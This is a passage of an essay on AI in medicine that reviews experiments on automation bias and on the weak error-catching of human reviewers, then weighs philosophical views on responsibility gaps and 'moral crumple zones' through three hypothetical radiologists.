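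Even this limited responsibility requires some power over the program. A doctor who finds three dangerous renewals in one sample should be able to stop the program that day, have someone recheck similar cases and contact the patients. If only the company can do those things, the company is supervising the program and the doctor can only report the problem.

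## Can the responsible person catch the AI's mistakes?

A doctor who can stop an AI program and a radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report both still have to notice when the AI is wrong. If they seldom do, making them responsible does little to protect patients, although it gives patients someone to complain about.

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept AI output that other evidence contradicts. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output, which researchers call automation neglect or AI aversion. A reviewer could avoid automation bias completely by ignoring the AI, so a fair test has to count both kinds of mistake.

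### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation before anyone studied it in hospitals. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced the events. These students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and map never did.

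The aid gave no alert during six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of the six, while students without it missed 0.2. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them. She calls these commission errors. In the head CT example, a radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a bleed that the software didn't mark, and a commission error by reporting a bleed only because the software marked one.

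Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for the others. An aid can therefore improve the average result while making its own mistakes harder to catch.

Radiologists have also trusted AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a randomized study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help didn't improve their accuracy on average because they gave its output too little weight. They gained most when they were unsure and the AI's prediction had high confidence. When its prediction had low confidence, it made their readings worse.

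### Radiologists given wrong answers

In the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product that the radiologists believed was real. Each suggestion gave a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

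According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, wrong AI suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience limited the drop. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones, who still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

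The experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a radiologist, but it can't show how often this happens at work. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong in three of every ten cases, if they found out about the errors.

A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for bulges in the arteries of the brain. Each read 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers it was 19 both times, but with so few readers this is weak evidence that the AI's mistakes don't affect experts, and they clearly did affect the experts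 in the mammography study.

Automation bias does less damage when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI, and the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 (2.3%). In 32 readings, the pathologist was less accurate after seeing the prediction, and the researchers found that the pathologist had adopted an AI error to the patient's detriment in only 12 of those. Pathologists were much more accurate with the AI than without it. A hospital would reasonably accept 12 such errors for that improvement, but a pathologist who signed one of those reports would still have to answer for it.

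### Doctors working with language models

Language models produce fluent written arguments for a diagnosis rather than just marking a spot on an image. A doctor might hope to catch a mistake by reading the argument.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary references. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

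Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained an error, so the gap on those three would be about 28 points if scores on the others were unaffected. Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants read them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have done better with no advice than with the flawed set.

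In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used an AI that made its own mistakes. They gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from the medical sources it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

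Physicians who were wrong at first switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right, and those who were right at first kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. These physicians didn't simply defer to the AI. They failed to adopt its correct answer about as often as they abandoned their own correct one, each in roughly a third of the cases where that mistake was possible.

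Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Many of those passages were presumably about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the particular claim. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own judgments determined which group each decision fell into, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the physicians examined the basis for the AI's answers, and it often misled them. That is a problem for the FDA's independent-review test, which exempts some software from regulation partly because doctors can examine the basis for its advice.

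Letting doctors see more of how the AI worked may make them less likely to distrust correct outputs. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools whose results doctors could verify. Doctors distrusted a correct output 37 times without the tools and 5 times with them. They trusted an incorrect output 67 times without the tools and 49 times with them, a much smaller improvement.

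Clinicians may do at least as well when the AI gives its view first, although mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US clinicians written cases and a customized version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's view, and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but clinicians scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first.

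One reason may be that the clinicians' answers also influenced the AI's. In a sample of cases where clinicians answered first, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who shows the AI a diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may therefore get an answer that partly repeats their own. Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI, though they rose in 36%.

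### What happens in 1,000 cases

The counts in Chanda and colleagues' experiment show what a reviewer adds. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physician nevertheless finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so physicians caught about 34% of the AI's errors. (The 64.6% figure is higher because it leaves out 44 decisions in which the physician was already wrong before seeing the AI's wrong answer. None of those 44 ended up right.)

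Suppose the same AI handles 1,000 cases and a doctor reviews every one. The AI makes 125 errors, and the doctor catches 42 and misses the other 83. If the doctor accepted everything the AI got right, review would cut errors by about a third.

But the physicians also finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions that the AI got right, or 10.4%, usually because they kept their own initial wrong answer. At that rate, 1,000 cases would include another 91 errors, for a total of 174. Physicians working alone would have made about 292 errors and the AI alone 125, so the AI helps physicians a great deal, but on these numbers their review makes the result worse than the AI's own.

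More generally, suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *r* of its correct outputs. Review then reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*r*. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to overturn wrongly. The table keeps the physicians' rates fixed (*c* = 34%, *r* = 10.4%) and changes only the AI's error rate.

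| AI's error rate | Errors by the AI alone | Errors the doctor catches | Errors that pass | Correct outputs the doctor overturns | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 125 | 42 | 83 | 91 | 174 |
| 7% | 70 | 24 | 46 | 97 | 143 |
| 2% | 20 | 7 | 13 | 102 | 115 |

The middle row is realistic. The physicians in the experiment worked with Llama 4, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. When Chanda and colleagues put GPT-5 into the same system, it answered 93% of a larger set of such questions correctly. If an AI is wrong in 7% of cases and a doctor catches a third of its errors, the doctor improves on the AI only by overturning fewer than about one in 40 of its correct outputs. With an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases, the limit is about one in 145.

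Real doctors would probably trust a better AI more, which would lower *r* but also *c*. The calculation also treats all errors as equal. A reviewer who misses many small mistakes but reliably catches the fatal ones could be worth having even if the total number of errors went up. None of these trials was designed to test whether doctors are better at catching the worst errors.

### When the AI would do better alone

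Combinations of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, to put results from different tasks on one scale. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than humans alone but 0.23 lower than the better of human and AI alone.

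The result depended mostly on whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. When the humans did, adding AI improved performance by 0.46 over the humans alone, but when the AI did, adding a human reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. An AI identified birds correctly 73% of the time and people did so 81% of the time, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and people 55%, but together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, a reviewer becomes less useful once the AI is better at the task than they are. In more than 95% of the systems the researchers analyzed, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how most hospitals use AI.

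Most of that evidence predates generative AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI and will keep updating itself. Combinations again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The uncertainty ranges for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the results don't show that people have become worse at working with AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results compared the combination with the AI alone as well as the human, and most of the papers are not about medicine. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step.

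The medical evidence is similar. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model scored 76% on written cases and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Clinicians did better with the customized system that Everett and colleagues tested on the same cases, but the AI alone still had the highest average, at 87%. Its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which teams of clinicians and AI beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

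A serious objection to drawing conclusions about hospitals from these trials is that most randomized evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient, picked out what matters and written it down. A doctor at the bedside may notice that the patient is confused or that the drug list is out of date, and can catch an AI error that comes from missing information. Written cases give the doctor no chance to do this, so they probably underestimate what a reviewer can contribute. But they also leave out interruptions, fatigue and long queues, which would have the opposite effect on the estimate.

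*AutoAnalysis* found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work into separate subtasks. This is a correlation between studies, so other differences between them may explain it. But the result fits the calculation, because a doctor who handles the parts they are better at has fewer chances to overturn correct output than one who reviews everything.

### Does having to answer for it improve the check?

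Holding reviewers accountable might make them more careful. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students on simulated flight tasks. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others.

The same research group published a related experiment that year on whether a second person helps, which Skitka also describes in her NASA report. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and another that they must. They also told a third group to check, and taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

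Students told they could check followed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they must check followed 3.3, which was not a statistically reliable improvement, and those who had learned about the errors followed 2.6. Neither the partner nor the "Verify" prompt made a difference, and nothing reduced omission errors. These were students with little at stake, but the result is a reason to doubt rules that require professionals to review all AI output. The doctors in Pakistan had also received training, and many still followed the flawed advice.

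In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in a simulator. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable causes pilots to check, because conscientious pilots may do both. The study does suggest that it is hard to make people feel responsible by telling them they are.

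An experiment with 52 students was more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, the students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable.

People may also try less hard when they feel the machine shares the job. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, calls this diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task unconsciously leave part of the responsibility to co-workers or an automated system. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

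### One responsible doctor, or several parties?

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether the way responsibility is divided changes how well doctors work with AI. They randomly assigned 105 licensed hospital doctors in China to four groups between December 2025 and January 2026. Excluding nine who failed attention checks left 24 in each group.

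Each doctor worked through ten written cases from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the doctor made a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses agreed, the doctor went on to the next case. If they differed, the doctor could revise.

The groups differed only in what they read about responsibility. One group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and another read that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group was not told who was responsible, so it is the closest match to leaving responsibility unclear.

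Liu and Wu's two main measures were the share of final diagnoses that were correct and the doctors' calibration. Calibration was the gap between a doctor's confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where a smaller gap is better.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Accuracy compared with control (95% confidence interval) | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allocation (control) | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
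| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic reminders | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Doctors who were given full responsibility did no better than the control group, where responsibility was left unclear. Out of 240 diagnoses per group, the fully responsible doctors got about 143 right and the control group 142. The group that shared responsibility equally did worst, with about 119 right. Its lower accuracy relative to the control group could be due to chance (P = .07), but its poorer calibration almost certainly isn't. The dynamic group did best on both accuracy and calibration, with about 172 right.

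The control group and the fully responsible group may have had similar results because licensed doctors already assume that they answer for their diagnoses, so telling them added nothing. If so, the experiment shows only that reminding doctors of their responsibility has no effect. The confidence interval is also wide enough to include a fairly large benefit or harm.

The gap between the equal and dynamic groups is harder to explain. Doctors in both groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than doctors in the other two groups, and the rates in both were similar. But the dynamic group finished 22 points ahead of the equal group. Following GPT-5.2 more often should have helped both groups or hurt both, depending on whether it was usually right. Either the dynamic group was better at choosing when to revise, or luck played a part, which could easily happen with 24 doctors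 in a group. Liu and Wu don't report how accurate GPT-5.2 was on these cases, which would have helped to settle the question. They suspect diffusion of responsibility in the equal group but didn't measure whether doctors felt less responsible.

The calibration scores are less impressive than they look. The dynamic group was wrong in 28% of cases, so an average gap of 0.040 makes sense only if it compares each doctor's average confidence with their average accuracy. A doctor who was 70% confident about every case and right in 70% of them would score perfectly but couldn't tell which diagnoses were wrong, as a reviewer must.

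The doctors in the experiment faced no patients, lawsuits or licensing boards, and they knew which rules they were working under. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors may start to ignore the reminders if they see them every day. Even so, a timely reminder looks more promising than a general statement that the doctor is responsible, and a hospital could test one cheaply. The reminder works only if doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because otherwise the software can't detect a disagreement. The reminder also can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

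## Is it fair to hold people responsible for work they only partly control?

The doctors in Liu and Wu's study diagnosed no better when they read that they were fully responsible. A rule that holds doctors responsible could be fair even if it doesn't improve care, as long as they deserve the blame when a patient is harmed.

Philosophers usually hold that people can be blamed for an outcome only if they had control over it and either knew the relevant facts or could have found them out. We would not normally blame a driver whose brakes fail without warning, because the driver lacked control, or a nurse who gives the wrong drug from a mislabeled bottle, because the nurse did not know it was the wrong drug.

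Three hypothetical radiologists who make the same mistake show how the conditions apply to the head CT. Each opens the scan of a patient who fell, sees that the bleeding detector has marked nothing, flicks through the slices in half a minute and signs a report of no bleeding. Each misses a bleed that a careful reading would have shown, and each patient ends up with brain damage.

- Dr. Ahmed had a quiet night and knew that the program misses about one bleed in ten.
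- Dr. Brandt also had a quiet night, but nobody had told her how often the program is wrong.
- Dr. Costa had forty scans to read in two hours. Nobody had told her the error rates either, and her hospital required her to use the program.

Ahmed meets both conditions. She knew the risk and had time to guard against it, although even trained doctors often accept wrong AI output.

Brandt had control but didn't know the program's error rate. That excuses her a little, especially if the vendor had let her believe the program caught everything. It doesn't excuse her much, because the evidence about this patient was on her screen and reading it was her task. Knowing the error rate would have helped her judge how far to trust the program in general, but not whether this patient was bleeding. It might even have reassured her. In Stockholm, about one head scan in 22 showed a bleed, but only one in 218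 of the scans that Aidoc left unmarked did.

Costa's case is harder. If a careful reading takes six minutes, she had time to read twenty of the forty scans that way. She could have read any one of them carefully, including this one, but not all of them. To blame her for this miss, we'd need a reason why she should have chosen this patient over the others, and the program had given her a reason to choose the others.

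### When nobody had enough control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will cause harms for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator has it while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
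3. A learning machine's behavior depends on its examples and experience, so its maker can't fully predict it or inspect what the machine has learned.
4. Often the operator can't supervise the machine either, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or does a job for which no expert is available.
5. Some harms from learning machines are therefore outside anyone's sufficient control.
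6. It would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those harms.

He illustrates the ordinary rule with a candle. If you burn down your house while using one normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine can do damage that fits neither case, because it can hurt somebody while working as its makers intended, which includes making some mistakes.

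One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Its developers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy person who is told they have cancer suffers harm, yet Matthias thinks the programmer did the best that anyone could. In a footnote he dismisses the obvious remedy of having an expert verify each diagnosis, arguing that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine.

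Hospitals have since bought the machine and kept the expert, a combination he thought pointless. Premise 4 is therefore false for Ahmed and Brandt, who could both have supervised the program, but close to true for Costa.

Premise 3 is also weaker than it seems. A developer can measure how often its program misses a bleed, even if it can't predict which ones it will miss. Matthias replies that a statistic doesn't help to settle responsibility because it can't rule out a particular error. But people can deserve blame for risks they know only as rates. A drug company that hides a one-in-a-thousand risk of liver failure deserves blame for the resulting deaths, even though it couldn't have predicted who would die. Matthias partly concedes this when he says that an elevator company might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers.

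That leaves a narrower gap than the one Matthias describes, made up of harms that still happen after the developer has tested the program and disclosed its errors, the hospital has chosen sensibly, and the radiologist has read with care. Most people would call those accidents. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

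### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worried that a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. She named the problem after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She drew the idea from earlier work on lawsuits over autopilots and developed it through accidents at a nuclear plant, on an airliner and with a self-driving car.

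The airliner was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings the autopilot stopped working, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the Airbus with fewer of its usual protections. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane, when he should have pushed it down.

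The plane's design made the mistake harder to notice. The two pilots' controls weren't linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

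The official French report listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the plane gave them, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. One typical story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France over the 2009 crash, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On May 21, 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible," as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reported. It fined each company the maximum of €225,000, and both said they would appeal. So a moral crumple zone needn't be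 permanent, but this one took 17 years to correct. "Solely" may also overstate the companies' responsibility, since the crew had enough information to recover.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They had no direct reading of the water level in a key tank and relied on an indirect one that was misleading. News reports and, at first, much of the official account blamed human error. Elish objects that the people who designed the control room, and the managers who had ignored a filter that kept clogging, largely escaped notice, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

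She also gives a medical case in which the operators did not become a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly, while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public.

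Radiologists are in a worse position than those technicians, because the bleed is visible on the scan. Anyone who views the scan after the patient's injury, knowing where to look, will wonder how the radiologist could have missed it. The complaint that AI places a superhuman burden on doctors fits Costa well, but it would be an excuse for Ahmed, who had all she needed to catch the error.

Matthias and Elish both start with a person who lacks control, but Matthias worries that nobody will take the blame, while Elish worries that too much of it will fall on whoever was closest. A remedy for one problem can easily cause the other. A hospital can close Matthias's gap by making a radiologist sign every report, but signing would make Costa a crumple zone. A rule that excused every radiologist who followed the software would protect Costa, but it would also excuse Ahmed.

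### Does anyone have to fill the gap?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects Matthias's conclusion. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarizes Tigard's argument as two cases. If we can trace a harm to a human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, then there is nobody we ought to blame, so there is still no gap.

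Most of Matthias's claim stands under the second possibility, because a patient has suffered harm and nobody deserves blame for it. Tigard denies only that this leaves a gap. He may be right about blame, since we don't speak of a gap when lightning kills somebody. But a family may also want someone to explain the harm, pay for it, or prevent the next one. Danaher describes a report for the European Commission that separates the lack of anyone to do these things from the lack of anyone to blame. Even if Tigard is right about blame, the program may miss a similar bleed tomorrow if nobody has a duty to find out why it missed this one.

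Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes a few of them, those that arise from tragic choices, in which any decision sacrifices something important. A doctor who has one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, will do something terrible to one of them whatever she decides. She can pretend the choice isn't tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the guilt. Passing it to another person only moves the distress. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher thinks it can sometimes be right to let a reliable machine decide and to blame nobody for the result.

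Danaher's argument doesn't help Ahmed or Brandt. Reading a head CT isn't a tragic choice, because the patient either has a bleed or doesn't. The argument could apply to Costa's queue, where more time for one patient meant less for another. But if managers could have hired a second radiologist and chose to save the money instead, they created the tragic choice, and Danaher's exemption shouldn't cover them.

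The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would be stricter. In an example that Danaher adapts from him, hospital managers let a machine allocate their budget, and the allocation goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why delegating the task to a machine should change that. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is bad, and that nobody should have to carry the blame for a tragic choice. His answer is convincing for ventilators. For ordinary hospital decisions Di Nucci has the better case, because otherwise managers could escape responsibility for anything difficult by buying software to do it, which Danaher acknowledges people will try.

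### Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision

Some philosophers would rather prevent gaps in responsibility by changing the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, began with autonomous weapons. Many scholars and policymakers agreed that humans must keep "meaningful" control over these weapons, but nobody had worked out in detail what that meant. They argue that a person who only presses a button when a light comes on is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. They propose two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

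Tracking means that the system responds to the facts and human reasons that matter morally. One program distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A program that detects bleeding could likewise learn to recognize the scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. It would score well at that hospital but miss a slow bleed in a patient who walked in.

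Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the operators as part of the system, so Costa has to be considered along with her program. Even if the program tracked bleeding well, she had three minutes per scan whether the patient had a mild headache or was losing consciousness. Unless she could take longer when a patient needed it, the system as a whole didn't track what mattered.

Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person must have been able to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects, but they need not have had control when the harm occurred. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot should check before takeoff whether the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty in an emergency. If he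 could have checked and didn't, he is responsible if they later prevent him from doing it.

This explains Brandt's case better than the two conditions for blame alone. If she had used the program for a year without asking about its errors, she was partly responsible for her ignorance. If she asked and the hospital or vendor wouldn't tell her, that responsibility shifts to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must build systems that let users make such checks.

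A hospital could misuse this duty to check by answering every complaint with the claim that the radiologist should have investigated the software beforehand. Radiologists would then again take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A resident on call can ask for error rates, but can hardly test a commercial product on 3,902 scans. The duty must be limited to what the person could realistically find out and act on.

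### Does accepting the job settle it?

A simpler answer is that radiologists accept responsibility when they accept the job. A ship's captain answers for the ship even while asleep, and a consultant (a senior specialist in a British hospital) answers for patients whom junior doctors treat overnight. Neither has to have caused a mistake to be responsible for it. Danaher mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, much as they are for human subordinates.

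This has a practical advantage for patients, who can't be expected to work out who controlled what. But captains and consultants have authority as well as responsibility. The US aviation rule that Elish quotes makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and also "the final authority" on its operation. A captain can refuse to sail in a storm, and a consultant can tell a struggling junior doctor to call before discharging anyone. Costa had the same responsibility, but she couldn't turn the program off, slow the queue or send for help.

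Consent is a further difficulty. A radiologist who joined the hospital before it bought the software agreed to read scans but never agreed to vouch for a program. Staying in the job is weak evidence that she consented if every other hospital nearby works the same way. Accepting a role can justify holding someone responsible if, as in Ahmed's case, they knew what it involved and it gave them the means to do it.

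### Owing an explanation without deserving blame

Costa may not deserve blame, but it would be strange if she owed the patient's family nothing. Kiener explains why in *AI and Responsibility*, using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A truck driver who is driving carefully runs over a child through bad luck. He isn't to blame, but we would think him callous if he told the parents it had nothing to do with him.

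Kiener argues that the driver is answerable to the parents. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they weren't at fault. The driver should explain what happened, assure the parents that he took care, and perhaps apologize. The explanation can be short, and he can still avoid blame by showing that he did what he should have done.

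To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promise to take your children to the beach and can't, you still have the reason you had for taking them, so you should do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologizing. Likewise, a driver still has the reason to protect pedestrians after the accident, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks we are answerable only for what reflects our judgment, and the careful driver's judgment was fine. Kiener admits that his argument isn't conclusive, but it fits medicine, where families reasonably expect a surgeon to come and explain a complication that nobody could have prevented.

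Kiener's first condition doesn't fit the head CT case perfectly, because the fall caused the bleed and the radiologist only failed to stop it from getting worse. To apply here, the condition has to cover failures to prevent harm. That seems a reasonable extension, since the radiologist was there to prevent this kind of harm.

Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias described. Engineers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and users can all contribute to a harm they had a duty to guard against, so many of them may have to answer for it. He accepts that this is hard to manage. A family could receive a dozen apologies, or none if everyone waits for someone else to apologize first.

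None of these philosophers discusses the three radiologists, but their views can be applied to them.

| View | Ahmed: time and error rates | Brandt: time, no error rates | Costa: neither, and a mandatory tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | To blame, because she could have supervised the program | Mostly to blame, because she could see the scan | Perhaps nobody is to blame |
| Elish | Blaming her is fair | Whoever withheld the error rates should share the blame | Blaming her makes her a crumple zone |
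| Tigard | To blame, so no gap | To blame, perhaps with others, so no gap | Either her managers are to blame or nobody is, and neither is a gap |
| Danaher | No tragic choice, so no welcome gap | The same as for Ahmed | A welcome gap only if the shortage was unavoidable |
| Tracking and tracing | Responsibility traces to her | It depends on whether she could have found out | It traces to whoever set up the work, if they could understand the system |
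| Responsibility from the role | Responsible | Responsible, but less so if she asked and got no answer | Not fully, because she lacked the authority |
| Kiener | Owes an explanation and an apology, and deserves blame | Owes both, and deserves some blame | Owes both, even if she deserves no blame |

Almost any of these views would justify blaming Ahmed, and none gives a good reason to put all the blame on Costa. The hospital, which chose her program and workload, is the most likely place to find somebody who deserves blame. But we might find only a manager there who had advertised for a second radiologist all year and had no applicants.

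Doctors may hesitate to apologize for fear that a lawyer will use the apology against them. Many US states keep a doctor's expressions of sympathy out of court, but fewer protect an admission of fault. Costa could truthfully tell the family that she read the scan, missed the bleed and is sorry, but in many states her admission that she missed the bleed could still be used against her in court.

She also can't explain to the family why the program missed the bleed, and she didn't decide that one radiologist should read forty scans in two hours. If the hospital sends her to meet them alone, she will have to face their anger about both. Someone who helped set that workload should join her and bring whatever explanation the developer can give for the miss.

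## What does this arrangement do to professional identity?

Dr. Costa's meeting with the family would be painful, but many doctors would think less of themselves if they sent somebody else. *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* uses "professional identity" to mean how professionals define themselves in terms of their work roles. Professionals usually claim expert judgment, the discretion to use it, care for the patient or client, and a willingness to answer for the result.

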